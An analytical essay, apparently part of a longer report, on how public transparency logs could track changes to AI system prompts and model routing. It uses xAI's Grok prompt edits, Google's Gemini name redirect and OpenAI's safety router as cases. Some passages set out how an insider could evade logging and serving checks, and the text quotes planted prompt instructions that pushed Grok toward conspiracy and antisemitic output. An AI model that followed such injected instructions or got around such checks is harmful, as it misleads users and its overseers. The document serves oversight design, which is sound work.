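xAI dated the edit to "approximately 3:15 AM PST". California uses daylight time in May, seven hours behind UTC, but PST is the winter time and is eight hours behind. The edit therefore took place at 10:15 UTC if the company meant the time on clocks in California, and at 11:15 UTC if it meant PST literally. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* converts it to 6:15 a.m. in New York, which is 10:15 UTC. This is probably right, because many Americans write "PST" all year.

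The one-hour difference would matter to anyone checking xAI's account. Suppose a user had saved an odd reply posted at 10:40 UTC. It came 25 minutes after the edit on one reading but 35 minutes before it on the other, in which case the edit could not have caused it. A log timestamp would have settled which reading was correct.

Sources also differ on when xAI posted the statement. American reporters place it on Thursday evening, but the copy embedded in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* is dated 16 May, a Friday. Both can be right if xAI posted it after midnight UTC, which was 5 p.m. on Thursday in California. VentureBeat's article includes a screenshot of Grok joking about the statement, and the file name gives the time as 10:10 p.m. on Thursday. Even if that was California time, the statement was public by 05:10 UTC on Friday.

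| Event | Time in California | Time in UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the reply bot's prompt | Wednesday 14 May, 3:15 a.m. | 14 May, 10:15 (11:15 if literally PST) |
| First public reports of odd replies | Wednesday, hour unclear | 14 May, or early on 15 May |
| The replies stop | Wednesday, hour unclear | 14 May, or early on 15 May |
| xAI acknowledges and explains the edit | Thursday 15 May, evening | 16 May, between about 00:00 and 05:10 |

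Users posted their screenshots before Wednesday ended in California, so the first public sign appeared less than 21 hours after the edit, and probably within a few hours. Engadget places the odd replies in the early hours of 14 May, although it may have based this on the time xAI gave for the edit. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with documenting the behavior first, but doesn't give a time.

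xAI acknowledged the edit between 37 and 43 hours after it was made. The edit was reversed in the meantime, so for most of Thursday users could see that the replies had stopped and that many had disappeared, but they had no official explanation. Even a log that published its entries a full day late would have confirmed the edit about 13 to 19 hours before xAI did.

### Three entries for the May edit

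Here is how the edit and its reversal might have looked in a digest-only log (a reconstruction with invented digests):

```
14 May, 10:15 UTC   e83a…4c10
14 May, ?           70f6…b2d9
```

If xAI restored the earlier prompt exactly, as The Decoder reports, the second digest would have matched an older entry, and a reader could have concluded on Wednesday that the company had changed something and put it back. The first entry would have attracted little attention on its own. 3:15 a.m. in California is an odd time for an edit, but an employee abroad or a scheduled job could have made a change then.

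Labelled entries would have shown that the change was to the system prompt of the reply bot on X. At the time, the investor Paul Graham wrote that the bot's behavior looked like a bug from a recent patch, while others suspected political interference. The labels would have confirmed suspicions of a prompt change more than a day before xAI did, and shown whether the company's separate chat assistant had received a new prompt at the same time.

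A full-text log entry would have shown the instruction itself, in principle before most users saw its effects. Outsiders instead had a text that Grok gave to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, which Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reproduces. According to this text, Grok was told to accept the white genocide narrative as real and to include this view "even if the query is unrelated". The wording would explain the replies very well, but Grok could have composed it from material like the users' posts and media reports that it cited as evidence of tampering in a different conversation. Platformer warned against trusting the text. If entries appeared immediately, the log would have contained the actual wording from 10:15 UTC onward.

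Somebody would still have had to read the log at that hour. A journalist could have set up an alert for any new line in Grok's prompt that mentioned a country, a politician or Musk. xAI's managers, who said they had not approved the edit, might have been the most useful readers because they could have reversed it at once.

The May edit was so clumsy that users discovered it without a log. A more careful edit might have told Grok to accept the narrative only when somebody asked about South Africa. Grok would have answered questions about baseball normally, and its slanted answers about South Africa would have looked like its usual output. A log entry containing the full text of the prompt would have exposed that edit as quickly as the clumsy one, but user complaints might never have. Platformer expected such interventions to become subtler over time.

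The text would also have helped explain a second controversy. On 15 May, Grok expressed doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested this might be a side effect of the unauthorized edit. But the prompts xAI published that Thursday, after the replies about South Africa had stopped, included the lines "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Those lines could also have caused the doubt. Earlier versions of the prompt would have let readers check whether the lines were present before 14 May or added during the repair.

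### Who made the edit

None of the three forms of entry would have shown who edited the prompt or on whose orders. xAI's statement did not name anyone. The Associated Press wrote that an employee had made the change. The Decoder, summarizing a later New York Times analysis, wrote that a staff member had acted alone.

Gizmodo suspected that Musk was involved in the edit, though it conceded that it had no proof. The day before the edit, he had shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, which the original poster said stood for murdered white farmers. Users asked Grok about it, and Grok replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo acknowledged that some workers might have seen Grok contradict their boss and wanted to tilt it in his favor, but it guessed that Musk had intervened, as he reportedly had with Twitter's algorithm in 2023. A log would have shown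 when the edit was made relative to these events, but that timing is consistent with both explanations.

Entries could include approvals. Suppose each xAI employee who may write or review prompts had a cryptographic key, and the log published numbers instead of names:

```
time       14 May, 10:15 UTC
component  system prompt, Grok reply bot on X
author     key 17
reviewer   none
```

A log entry with no reviewer listed would have supported xAI's claim that the edit had bypassed review. The entry would also have existed before xAI had any reason to make that claim, which matters because a company has an obvious interest in calling an embarrassing change unauthorized after the fact. If the entry had listed a reviewer, xAI would have had to explain why that person's approval did not count. The February entry might well have listed one, since the edit may have gone unnoticed in a larger update.

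A key identifies an account, so even this entry would not show whether key 17's owner made the edit or, if so, whether someone else wanted it made. An internal audit trail like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose could link the key to a name and perhaps to a written request, but it would not record a spoken one.

### Whether an insider could bypass the log

These entries would exist only if a person or an automated system had recorded the edit. Whoever made the edit had already bypassed one control and had good reason to bypass a public log too. How easily they could have done so depends on which step in the process creates the entry.

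If xAI's log had been a page that staff updated after reviewers approved a change, an edit that bypassed review would not have appeared in it. Readers would have found no new entry on 14 May while Grok was talking about South Africa, and anyone who trusted the log would have ruled out the prompt and looked for the fault in the weights or the search results. xAI could have added an entry on Thursday, giving outsiders a permanent copy of its explanation with Thursday's timestamp, but no warning.

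A stricter design makes serving depend on logging. Before a server uses a new prompt, it could run this check:

```
1. Compute the digest of the new prompt.
2. Fetch the latest log entry for this product, with
   its proof of inclusion and the signed root.
3. Verify the signature and the proof.
4. If the digests match, load the new prompt.
   If not, keep the old prompt and alert the staff.
```

Browsers enforce Certificate Transparency in a similar way. With this check, an employee who skipped the review would still have to publish the prompt's digest, or its text if the log required it, before Grok would follow the prompt. The check alone would not have stopped the May edit, because the employee could have logged it. To block it, the server would also have had to require a reviewer's signature.

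xAI has not said how its review was circumvented, so it is hard to be sure which control would have worked. The employee may have used an administrator's right to skip the review, or changed the text directly in a running system. The server's check would cover both routes. If a colleague had approved the edit without reading it, the signature would have been valid and only the published text could have given the edit away.

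Insiders would still have ways around the check:

| What the insider does | What the public log would show |
|---|---|
| Logs the edit under a dull label such as "minor fixes" | An entry, but the content only if the log is full-text |
| Adds the instruction to search results or a tool description | Nothing, unless the log covers those texts too |
| Sends users to a server that does not run the check | A routing change, if the log covers routing and that change is logged |
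| Removes the check from the serving code | Nothing, unless something outside that code verifies it |

The February edit shows that the second route is a real risk. According to Walls, the instruction was in the part of the prompt that handled search results. If the servers had checked only the main instructions about Grok's character and tone, the line about Musk and Trump could have gone live without a log entry. The check would have to cover all the text the company gives the model, except changeable material such as the date or the retrieved posts. That material could also carry an instruction, so the log would need to record the rules for inserting it.

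To remove the check itself, an insider would need access to the serving code, which can be much harder to get than access to a text file. Trusted hardware like that used in *Atlas* could let outsiders verify that the servers were running the version with the check. Without such hardware, they would have to rely on the company's word. An owner or senior executive could also order staff to disable the check, but more people would then know about the edit than if one employee acted alone.

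A drawback of the check is that the company cannot load a new prompt when the log is unavailable, even to remove a harmful one. The company would want an emergency override, which an insider could abuse too. One compromise is an override that can only restore a prompt already in the log, so an insider could misuse it only to bring back an old prompt. This would have been enough for xAI in both episodes, since it needed only to remove the new instruction.

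### What xAI promised

In its May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock and deal with those that its automated systems missed.

xAI published the prompts immediately. xAI's GitHub page describes the collection as covering both the chat assistant and the reply bot on X. This came close to a full-text log, and went further than anything OpenAI had done about ChatGPT's prompts after April. But employees had to copy the text to GitHub by hand. Someone who edited the live prompt secretly would hardly have published the new version, so the May edit could have happened again without appearing there. In July, after more trouble with Grok, Willison urged xAI to make the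 collection update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

Soon after xAI promised stricter review and published the prompts, an outside programmer used GitHub to propose a line telling Grok always to regard claims of white genocide as true. According to NZCity, other users left approving comments and an xAI engineer accepted the proposal. xAI reversed the change before it took effect on X. The programmer argued that if an outsider could get this far, a rogue employee could do so even more easily. The incident shows that the published prompt could differ from the live one. Until the reversal, readers of the GitHub page would have seen an instruction that the bot on X was not following.

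The statement did not specify the new checks, so outsiders could not judge whether they would have stopped the employee in May. In the February case, if The Decoder's report is right, requiring a review would not have been enough, because the reviewers missed the line. They would have needed to see each change to the prompt separately instead of as part of a larger update.

A monitoring team might have caught the May replies sooner, particularly since the edit took effect in the middle of the night in California. The February edit would have been much harder to catch. Someone who finds an answer about misinformation reasonable will not notice that Grok has ignored half the sources, and both users and Grok's staff would have had to read the prompt to find out why.

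## Grok in July 2025: published prompts and unpublished code

On 8 July 2025, Grok's reply bot on X praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub for nearly eight weeks, as it had promised after the unauthorized edit in May. Outsiders could therefore look up recent changes to the prompt, and they found a new line about "politically incorrect" claims that plausibly explained the posts. Three days later, xAI instead blamed old instructions that a code update had added to the bot's input. At least one of the lines it blamed had never appeared in the published files.

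### Two changes in two days

xAI made the first change over the weekend of 4 July. Political Wire's *Musk's AI Model Updated to Be More 'Politically Incorrect'* (2025), which relays a report by The Verge, quotes two new instructions. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The full sentence, which Willison (2025) copied from the published prompt, adds a condition that the short quotation leaves out: the claims had to be well substantiated.

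xAI described the second change in a thread on X late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. on Monday 7 July, California time, xAI had updated "an upstream code path", meaning code that handles a request before it reaches the bot. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, ones that xAI had stopped using. The company said that the underlying language model had nothing to do with it, and that the update was active for 16 hours. That fits the other time it gave, since it switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday.

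In this table, all times are in California, seven hours behind UTC:

| Time | Published prompt | Code and bot | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Sunday 6 July | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line | | The new text, on GitHub |
| Monday 7 July, 11 p.m. | | The update starts to append old instructions | |
| Tuesday 8 July, 3 a.m. | | | Political Wire reports the new line |
| Tuesday, morning | | xAI notices bad replies | Press reports complaints of a rightward tilt |
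| Tuesday, 3:13 p.m. | | xAI disables the bot | The replies stop |
| Tuesday, late | xAI removes the line | | The removal, on GitHub |
| Friday 11 July, late | | | xAI blames the code update |
| Tuesday 15 July | xAI restores the line | | |

The repository worked well for the first change. By 7:53 a.m. on Tuesday, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had connected the complaints to the new instructions. In April, by contrast, people who wanted to know OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT depended on a hacker's unconfirmed copy. The repository gave no warning of the second Grok change, and users waited almost four days for an explanation.

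### Which text caused the posts

The published line was the obvious suspect because it was new and seemed to invite offensive answers. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond, and that making them more politically incorrect will produce "a flood of politically incorrect posts". On 10 July, Willison's best guess was that the two new instructions had caused the problem.

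xAI's own behavior also pointed that way. The news report *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* relates that the line disappeared from GitHub late on Tuesday. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who pointed out the deletion, suggested that the line might have caused the posts. But the deletion shows only that somebody at xAI suspected the line or wanted to be careful. A company in the middle of a scandal will remove anything that looks bad, and xAI had not yet finished its investigation.

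The timing favors xAI's later account. The line had been in the published prompt for at least a day before the code update, and in that time users mostly complained about political slant. The worst posts came on Tuesday, after the update. A week later xAI put the line back, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, and no similar burst of Nazi posts is known to have followed. If the line alone had been enough to produce the MechaHitler posts, one would have expected similar posts when it was restored.

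xAI also said that it had run ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. Here that would mean taking out individual instructions, giving the bot the same posts to answer, and comparing the replies. The company blamed three of the appended lines, which Willison reproduces. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third to answer "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. Together, xAI concluded, they made the bot put engagement ahead of its values and echo whatever hate speech was already in the thread.

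This mechanism is plausible, but it does not explain everything. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without user prompting. An instruction to match a thread's tone cannot explain those unless the thread was already extreme, though the line about giving offense might. Musk's remark on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" does not explain the unprompted references either. xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, and it had an interest in the outcome, because leftover code is less embarrassing than a sentence someone at the company had deliberately added two days earlier.

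Both explanations could be partly right. If the bot was using the published prompt, then from Monday night it received the new line and the old instructions together, and each may have strengthened the other's effect. xAI's explanation of the ablations covers the appended lines but not the published one. The useful experiment would compare all four combinations of the published line and the old instructions, each present or absent, as with the prompts and weights of GPT-4o. Outsiders now have both texts and could try a version of this experiment, although they would not know exactly where the old instructions appeared in the input.

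The programmer Ian Bicking raised a more basic objection, which Willison added to his post. He thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, since a small prompt edit cannot push other companies' models into Nazism. On this view, the fault lay partly in how xAI had trained the model, and the prompt only exposed it. This is consistent with xAI's statement if the company meant that Monday's update did not change the model's weights. If Bicking is right, even a complete record of the prompt text would have identified the trigger without explaining why it had such a strong effect.

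The evidence therefore supports xAI's account of what triggered Tuesday's posts better than the first guess, though most of it comes from xAI. On 12 July, Willison added a correction noting that xAI now blamed a different set of instructions, which its published prompts had not included.

### The prompt file and the text the model receives

The published prompt may have been accurate the whole time. As far as anyone knows, xAI did not edit that file between Monday night and Tuesday afternoon, so a reader who checked GitHub during those 16 hours would have seen the right text and drawn the wrong conclusion. The model was answering a longer text that the code had put together from several parts:

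```
P   published system prompt        on GitHub
A   old instructions, 11 lines     not on GitHub as a set
T   the thread on X                different every time

before the update    P ‖ T
after the update     P ‖ A ‖ T
```

(The order of the parts is a guess.) A log of the prompt file would have recorded H(P), which stayed the same when the update went live. A log of the assembled instructions, leaving out the changing thread, would have recorded H(P) before 11 p.m. and H(P ‖ A) afterward. The two logs would have looked something like this (a reconstruction in California time, with a question mark where the public record gives no answer):

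```
LOG OF THE PROMPT FILE
by 6 July             new digest
8 July, late          new digest

LOG OF THE ASSEMBLED INSTRUCTIONS
by 6 July             new digest
7 July, 11 p.m.       new digest
8 July, 3:13 p.m.     bot disabled
?                     new digest
```

In a full-text log, the important entry would have been the extra one at 11 p.m., which would have contained the eleven old instructions, including "You are maximally based" ("based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions). An outsider might have missed it at that hour, but xAI could have had a program raise an alarm because the assembled text had changed while nobody had changed the prompt. xAI says that it noticed the bad replies on Tuesday morning, but it did not switch the bot off until the afternoon.

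The server check described for the May edit would have missed this fault, because it runs before the server loads a new prompt. On 7 July the prompt file would have passed, and the code would have added the old instructions afterward. To catch it, the check would have to run on the complete prompt, just before the model receives it.

As with ChatGPT's prompt, the digest would have to leave out whatever varies between requests, which here includes the thread and any search results. If the programmers had marked too much as variable, for example by labeling the whole block containing the old instructions "context for the post", the log would not have recorded the eleven lines.

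A company could instead log a digest of its serving code. That would have created a public entry for the 11 p.m. update, but companies constantly change their serving code in ways that don't affect the answers. xAI did not expect this update to alter the prompt, so it would probably have labeled the change a routine repair. A digest of the assembled instructions would have distinguished this update from the harmless ones without anyone having to predict its effect.

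These records also would not have covered what Grok read on the internet. Grok 4, a new model that xAI released the day after the posts, had no surname. When users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral meme about MechaHitler. The harmful text came in through T, or more precisely through search results, while the instructions stayed the same. Willison reports that xAI responded on 15 July by telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

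Outsiders had asked about controls beyond the published prompt well before this. The Decoder's report on the May episode noted that someone had called for more transparency about them, and that Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who had explained the February edit, replied "Good point".

Even xAI's later disclosure quotes one of the appended instructions in two different ways. The full list has "You tell like it is", but the passage identifying the lines xAI blames has "You tell it like it is". At most one of these can be the exact text the model received. The missing word hardly matters to a human reader, but the two versions have different digests, so a digest logged on 7 July would have shown which, if either, was right.

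The list also overlaps with prompts xAI had published. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) reports that the mid-May files already included the instruction to be "extremely skeptical". But Willison searched the repository's history for the line about people who are politically correct and did not find it. The old instructions may date from before May, when xAI was not yet publishing its prompts. If so, readers would have needed a log that started with the bot's first version to recognize the instructions when they returned.

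### What Git records

xAI's repository uses Git, a program for keeping track of changes to files. Each saved change is called a commit, and its identifier is a hash computed roughly like this:

C3 = H(files ‖ C2 ‖ author ‖ date ‖ message)

C2 is the identifier of the previous commit. If somebody alters an old commit, its identifier changes, and so does the identifier of every later commit. In this respect Git resembles the append-only log described in the first section, and people sometimes treat a public repository as if it were such a log.

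The owner of a Git repository, however, can replace the whole chain. Git lets a programmer write a new history, with a line removed from an old file, and publish it over the existing one. The new chain is consistent, so a later visitor has no reason to suspect a change. A proper log prevents this, provided that somebody saved the earlier roots its operator signed, because the new history would contradict them.

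If xAI rewrote the history of its prompt repository, other people's copies could help reveal the change. According to xAI's GitHub page, the repository had 500 forks, or copies in other users' accounts, by September 2026. A fork made in August 2025 would still contain the original July history. But each fork is only as recent as its owner's last update, and somebody would have to compare it with xAI's version to find the change.

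Commit dates are weaker still, because the person making a commit can choose them. Willison (2026) did so openly when he had an AI tool turn Anthropic's published prompts into a Git repository with "fake git commit dates", so that he could browse the changes in order. A company could use the same feature to backdate a prompt from Friday to Monday. A log with saved roots would reveal the backdating, because Monday's root would not include the entry.

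An accurate commit date can also mislead, because it records when somebody saved a change to a file, not when the change reached users. xAI's employees updated the public files by hand. If they deployed the "politically incorrect" line on Friday 4 July and copied it to GitHub on Sunday, someone comparing Saturday's replies with the repository would have wrongly concluded that Grok was leaning right before the prompt changed. The day the line reached users remains uncertain.

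There is no sign that xAI rewrote or backdated anything in July. The text it blamed had never been in the repository, so signed roots would only have preserved the omission. Gruber (2025) complained that publishing prompt changes had been xAI's main "trust us" argument after May, and that "they don't publish all of them". He was right that not every change was published, but if the old instructions came back by accident, xAI did not know it had made a change and so did not decide to hide it. Willison's proposal to update the repository automatically with each new prompt would have helped prevent late or forgotten updates. It would have caught the July fault only if the software had copied the assembled text rather than the prompt file.

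### Missing prompts and a long silence

After July, readers could use the repository to follow xAI's repairs. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject, and xAI published a series of edits meant to stop it. In one, xAI told the model that its answers must come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". In another, xAI told it to avoid searching the web for questions about Grok's identity. Somebody later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction, so readers could see that the first wording had not been enough.

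The files sometimes included reasons. The Decoder (2025) reports that a developer wrote in a prompt comment on 13 July that deferring to Musk's views was undesirable for a truth-seeking AI and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". This comment was more informative than most release notes, but the repository would not record the fix itself, which would be in the model's weights.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of eight AI companies, credited xAI in November with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. It lists five sets: the Grok 4 prompts for the website and X, the Grok 3 prompt, the prompt for a feature that explains posts, the prompt for the reply bot, and short texts that xAI inserts before requests to Grok through its API. Of the eight companies, only xAI and Anthropic published prompts.

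The list does not cover all of xAI's products. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes instructions exposed on Grok's website, including those for a doctor, a therapist, a romantic anime character called Ani and a persona told to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. None of these appears in the institute's list. Someone relying on the repository could have believed that Grok had no instruction to promote conspiracy theories, although one of its personas did.

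The updates also became rare. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed no change to the prompts since 2 September, although the company had released a new model, Grok 4 Fast, in between. The next update, on 18 November, was still the latest in September 2026, although xAI had updated three of its other repositories as recently as 10 September. In the meantime, the number of open issues, where people report problems or ask questions, had risen from 46 to 66.

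xAI probably kept changing its prompts during those ten months but stopped publishing them, since it had earlier edited them several times in a single fortnight. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the prompts of its chat products, so he apparently no longer counted xAI. The repository's description still lists the prompts for both the chat assistant and the bot on X, and a newcomer could easily mistake the November files for current ones.

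A log could make this kind of silence easier to interpret if the operator signed its root once a day, even when there was nothing to add. A new signature over the same number of entries would amount to a statement that the configuration had not changed since the day before. If the signatures stopped, readers would know that the operator had abandoned the log. xAI could still have signed falsely, but it would have had to do so every day.

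### Replaying the published prompts

While xAI was regularly publishing Grok's prompts, anyone could measure their effect by placing a past version before a question, sending both to Grok through the API, and seeing how the answer changed. The New York Times did this in September 2025 for a story called "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image".

According to The Decoder, the reporters combined 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, with the prompts that xAI had used at different times. WBUR (2025) reports that they collected thousands of answers. Even ten versions of the prompt would give only 410 answers if each question were asked once per version, so the reporters must have repeated the questions many times.

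The dated results, pieced together from The Decoder and Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, look like this:

| Version of the prompt | Relevant instruction | Grok's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | | would not say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | may be "politically incorrect" | said the left was associated with more violent incidents |
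| Just after the 8 July posts | that line removed | shifted significantly to the left |
| 11 July | do not blindly trust mainstream media | further right on more than half of the questions |

"More than half" means at least 21 of the 41. The shift was strongest on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion, discrimination and other social questions, and Heise reports that it had moved further left on them. Editing the prompts could evidently shift the answers, but more effectively on some subjects than on others. The answers also moved right on 11 July, before xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line on 15 July, so that line was not the only instruction with a political effect.

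The method's main advantage is that it keeps the model fixed. Musk had publicly objected to Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilization and promised to "fix that by morning", after which Grok named low fertility rates. Outsiders could not tell from the changed answer alone whether xAI had edited the prompt, retrained the model or altered its search results. If the same model gives the old answer with the old prompt and the new answer with the new prompt, the prompt's wording is enough to explain the change. With only digests or labels, outsiders could have dated each edit but not run this test.

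The Times also tried a version of Grok for businesses that runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused Grok's slant on X. The comparison supports this, though the two products may differ in other ways.

A replay does not reproduce exactly what users saw, because Grok on X also receives the thread and can search. The API may also add text, since the Future of Life Institute's list includes instructions that xAI inserts before API requests. If those instructions were already in use when the Times ran its tests, each historical prompt was one part of a longer input, much as the published prompt was on 8 July. The added text would affect all the versions alike, so comparing them would still be informative, but the absolute position of the answers would be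 less reliable.

Of the prompts in the repository, the one for the morning of 8 July would mislead a researcher most if she replayed it. It contains the "politically incorrect" line but none of the appended instructions that xAI blamed, so if she got no praise of Hitler, she would have tested a prompt the bot was not using. She could now add the eleven lines from xAI's statement by hand. She would have no prompt to replay for Grok's answers in 2026, because the newest published one dates from November 2025.

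## Model names that came to serve a different model

The New York Times could measure the effect of Grok's old prompts because it sent them all to the same model. Researchers can request the same model name every time, but the provider decides which model answers. DeepSeek and Google have pointed existing API names to new models. In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI was sending some of their messages to a model they hadn't selected.

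### From a name to a model

A request to an API contains the user's text and the name of a model. The provider's server looks up the name in a table, which for the invented chatbot Larch might look like this:

```
name requested      snapshot that answers
larch-latest        larch-0310
larch-0310          larch-0310
```

An engineer redirects the alias larch-latest by changing the first row. Every customer who uses that name then gets the new snapshot, either immediately or as the rollout reaches them. Their programs send the same name as before and receive answers in the same format.

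Message-level routing adds a classifier that reads the message and perhaps the earlier conversation. If it finds signs of, say, a cyberattack, the server overrides the table and sends the message to a different model.

```
alias      model = table[name]
routing    model = rule(name, message, conversation, account)
```

The model behind an alias changes only when somebody edits the table, so the change has a date. Under a routing rule, two messages in the same conversation can go to different models even if nobody changes anything between them.

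The model behind a name can also depend on the customer's plan. According to OpenAI's notes for 7 October 2026, "GPT-6" in ChatGPT means GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans, while the Pro reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. Two people comparing their experiences of GPT-6 may be talking about different models.

### Ten releases called deepseek-chat

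The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the API name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found ten documented releases behind this name over nineteen months. At one point DeepSeek upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder, its name for a programming model, to DeepSeek V2.5. It kept both names to avoid breaking existing programs, so anyone who then compared the two would have been testing the same model twice.

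Aliases are useful to developers who want improvements without editing their programs, and DeepSeek recorded these releases in its public notes. But an undated test result for "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of the ten. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall surveyed publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently serve. Even with such a list, a reader can identify the model behind an old result only if the provider keeps past versions of the list.

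### The dated Gemini name

Google's redirect of May 2025 was more surprising, because the name contained a date. Developers had been using the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to call a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 6 May, Google released a new version, 05-06. Near the end of the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that the 03-25 name "now points to the most recent version" and that they did not need to do anything.

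Willison (2025) had rushed to update his own software to support the new name before he read about the redirect. He objected the same day to redirecting a name with a clear date in it. On Google's developer forum, a long thread called *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* described the redirect as silent. It was not silent by the definition used here, since Google had named the new version on the day of the change. But Google gave developers no advance notice, whereas OpenAI had announced its GPT-4 alias switch two weeks ahead in 2023.

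Many developers evidently missed the sentence. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025), a developer who had received an email about the end of the 05-06 model asked what would happen to 03-25, saying "We're using it." Another developer replied that 03-25 had gone weeks earlier.

The redirect also broke programs. One developer posted the technical data from a failed request to the 03-25 name, and it listed the model version as 05-06. The request had used 17,112 tokens, including 8,920 of input. The remaining 8,192, exactly the limit the developer had hit, went to the model's reasoning and answer. The new model had apparently used so many of them on reasoning that it could not finish its answer. Another developer in the thread, a paying customer whose replies had been cut short for a week, spent hours looking for the fault in his own code.

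Google's defenders in the thread correctly said that its documentation allowed preview models to change without notice. The critics replied that the documentation did not mention dated names, and that public benchmarks have to test previews because finished versions arrive months later. The critics' argument seems better, since a date in a model name has little use if it does not identify a version. One developer would have preferred the old name to stop working, because an error message would have revealed the change immediately.

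According to the thread's later title, Google formally responded after eight days, but a participant then complained that the company still had not clarified what its names meant. Google later redirected the newer name too. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer asked why the answers had become worse, and a reply, apparently from Google's staff, explained that 05-06 now pointed to gemini-2.5-pro.

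### One log entry for an alias

An alias change is the easiest kind for a log to record. A single labelled entry could have contained everything a developer needed to know about the redirect of 6 May (a reconstruction with invented digests, and a question mark where the public record gives no answer):

```
6 May 2025, ?   Gemini API
name            gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25
old target      03-25 weights   9f41…c2d0
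new target      05-06 weights   03be…7a18
```

Developers could have had a program watch the log for the model names in their code and alert them to a change within minutes. The paying customer would have known where to look before searching his own program. The API's model version field already identified the model, but only people who thought to check it would have noticed. Users of other companies' products could not check this field as easily. In *Discussion of gemini-2.5-pro-05-06*, on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user noted that Cursor still displayed the old name.

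Digests would also have helped developers find the March model, which Google still served elsewhere. Some developers tested the 03-25 name on Vertex AI, Google's service for cloud customers. They fixed the random seed, set the temperature to 0, and compared the text, token counts and log probabilities of the replies. They concluded that the name still led to the March model there, although it led to the May model on the Gemini API. If both services had logged digests of their weights, anyone could have checked this by comparing the digests, provided Google stored the weights in the same format on both.

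A free experimental name, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, also caused confusion. A developer who tested it on 7 May found that it still served the March model, according to *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). He thought Google had briefly redirected this name too and then changed it back. A configuration log would have shown whether he was right. Soon afterward, Google paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand, and the experimental name stopped working on the Gemini API.

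According to the forum thread, the maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, had found a mistake in their cost figures for the March model but could not correct them because of the redirect on the Gemini API. A log covering both services could have shown them that the March model was available on Vertex AI, but only Google could have undone the redirect and restored the model to the Gemini API.

### GPT-4o selected, GPT-5 answering

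OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT accounts in August 2025, along with its other older models, when it launched GPT-5. Existing GPT-4o conversations then opened in GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Willison quotes Altman promising "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it.

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI explained that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to manipulate. It did not give a start date or the exact rule.

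In *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, a subscriber who had selected GPT-4o reported that "GPT-5" was listed under the replies. *Complaints about secretly switching models* says that ChatGPT still displayed "GPT-4o". Both could be right if the menu kept the user's choice while a label under each reply named the model that had written it. These complaints may not all concern the new routing, because the subscriber got GPT-5 more than 90% of the time, which is a high rate for a rule about sensitive conversations.

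The technical data that ChatGPT sends with each reply provided firmer evidence. On 27 September, a user reported on X that this data named a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing "a new safety routing system". Willison (2025) quotes his statement under the date of 28 September, but Turley posted it on X at 20:12 UTC on 27 September, slightly less than ten hours after the user's post at 10:23 UTC. These times are encoded in the ID numbers of the two posts, which Lex (2025) links to in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*.

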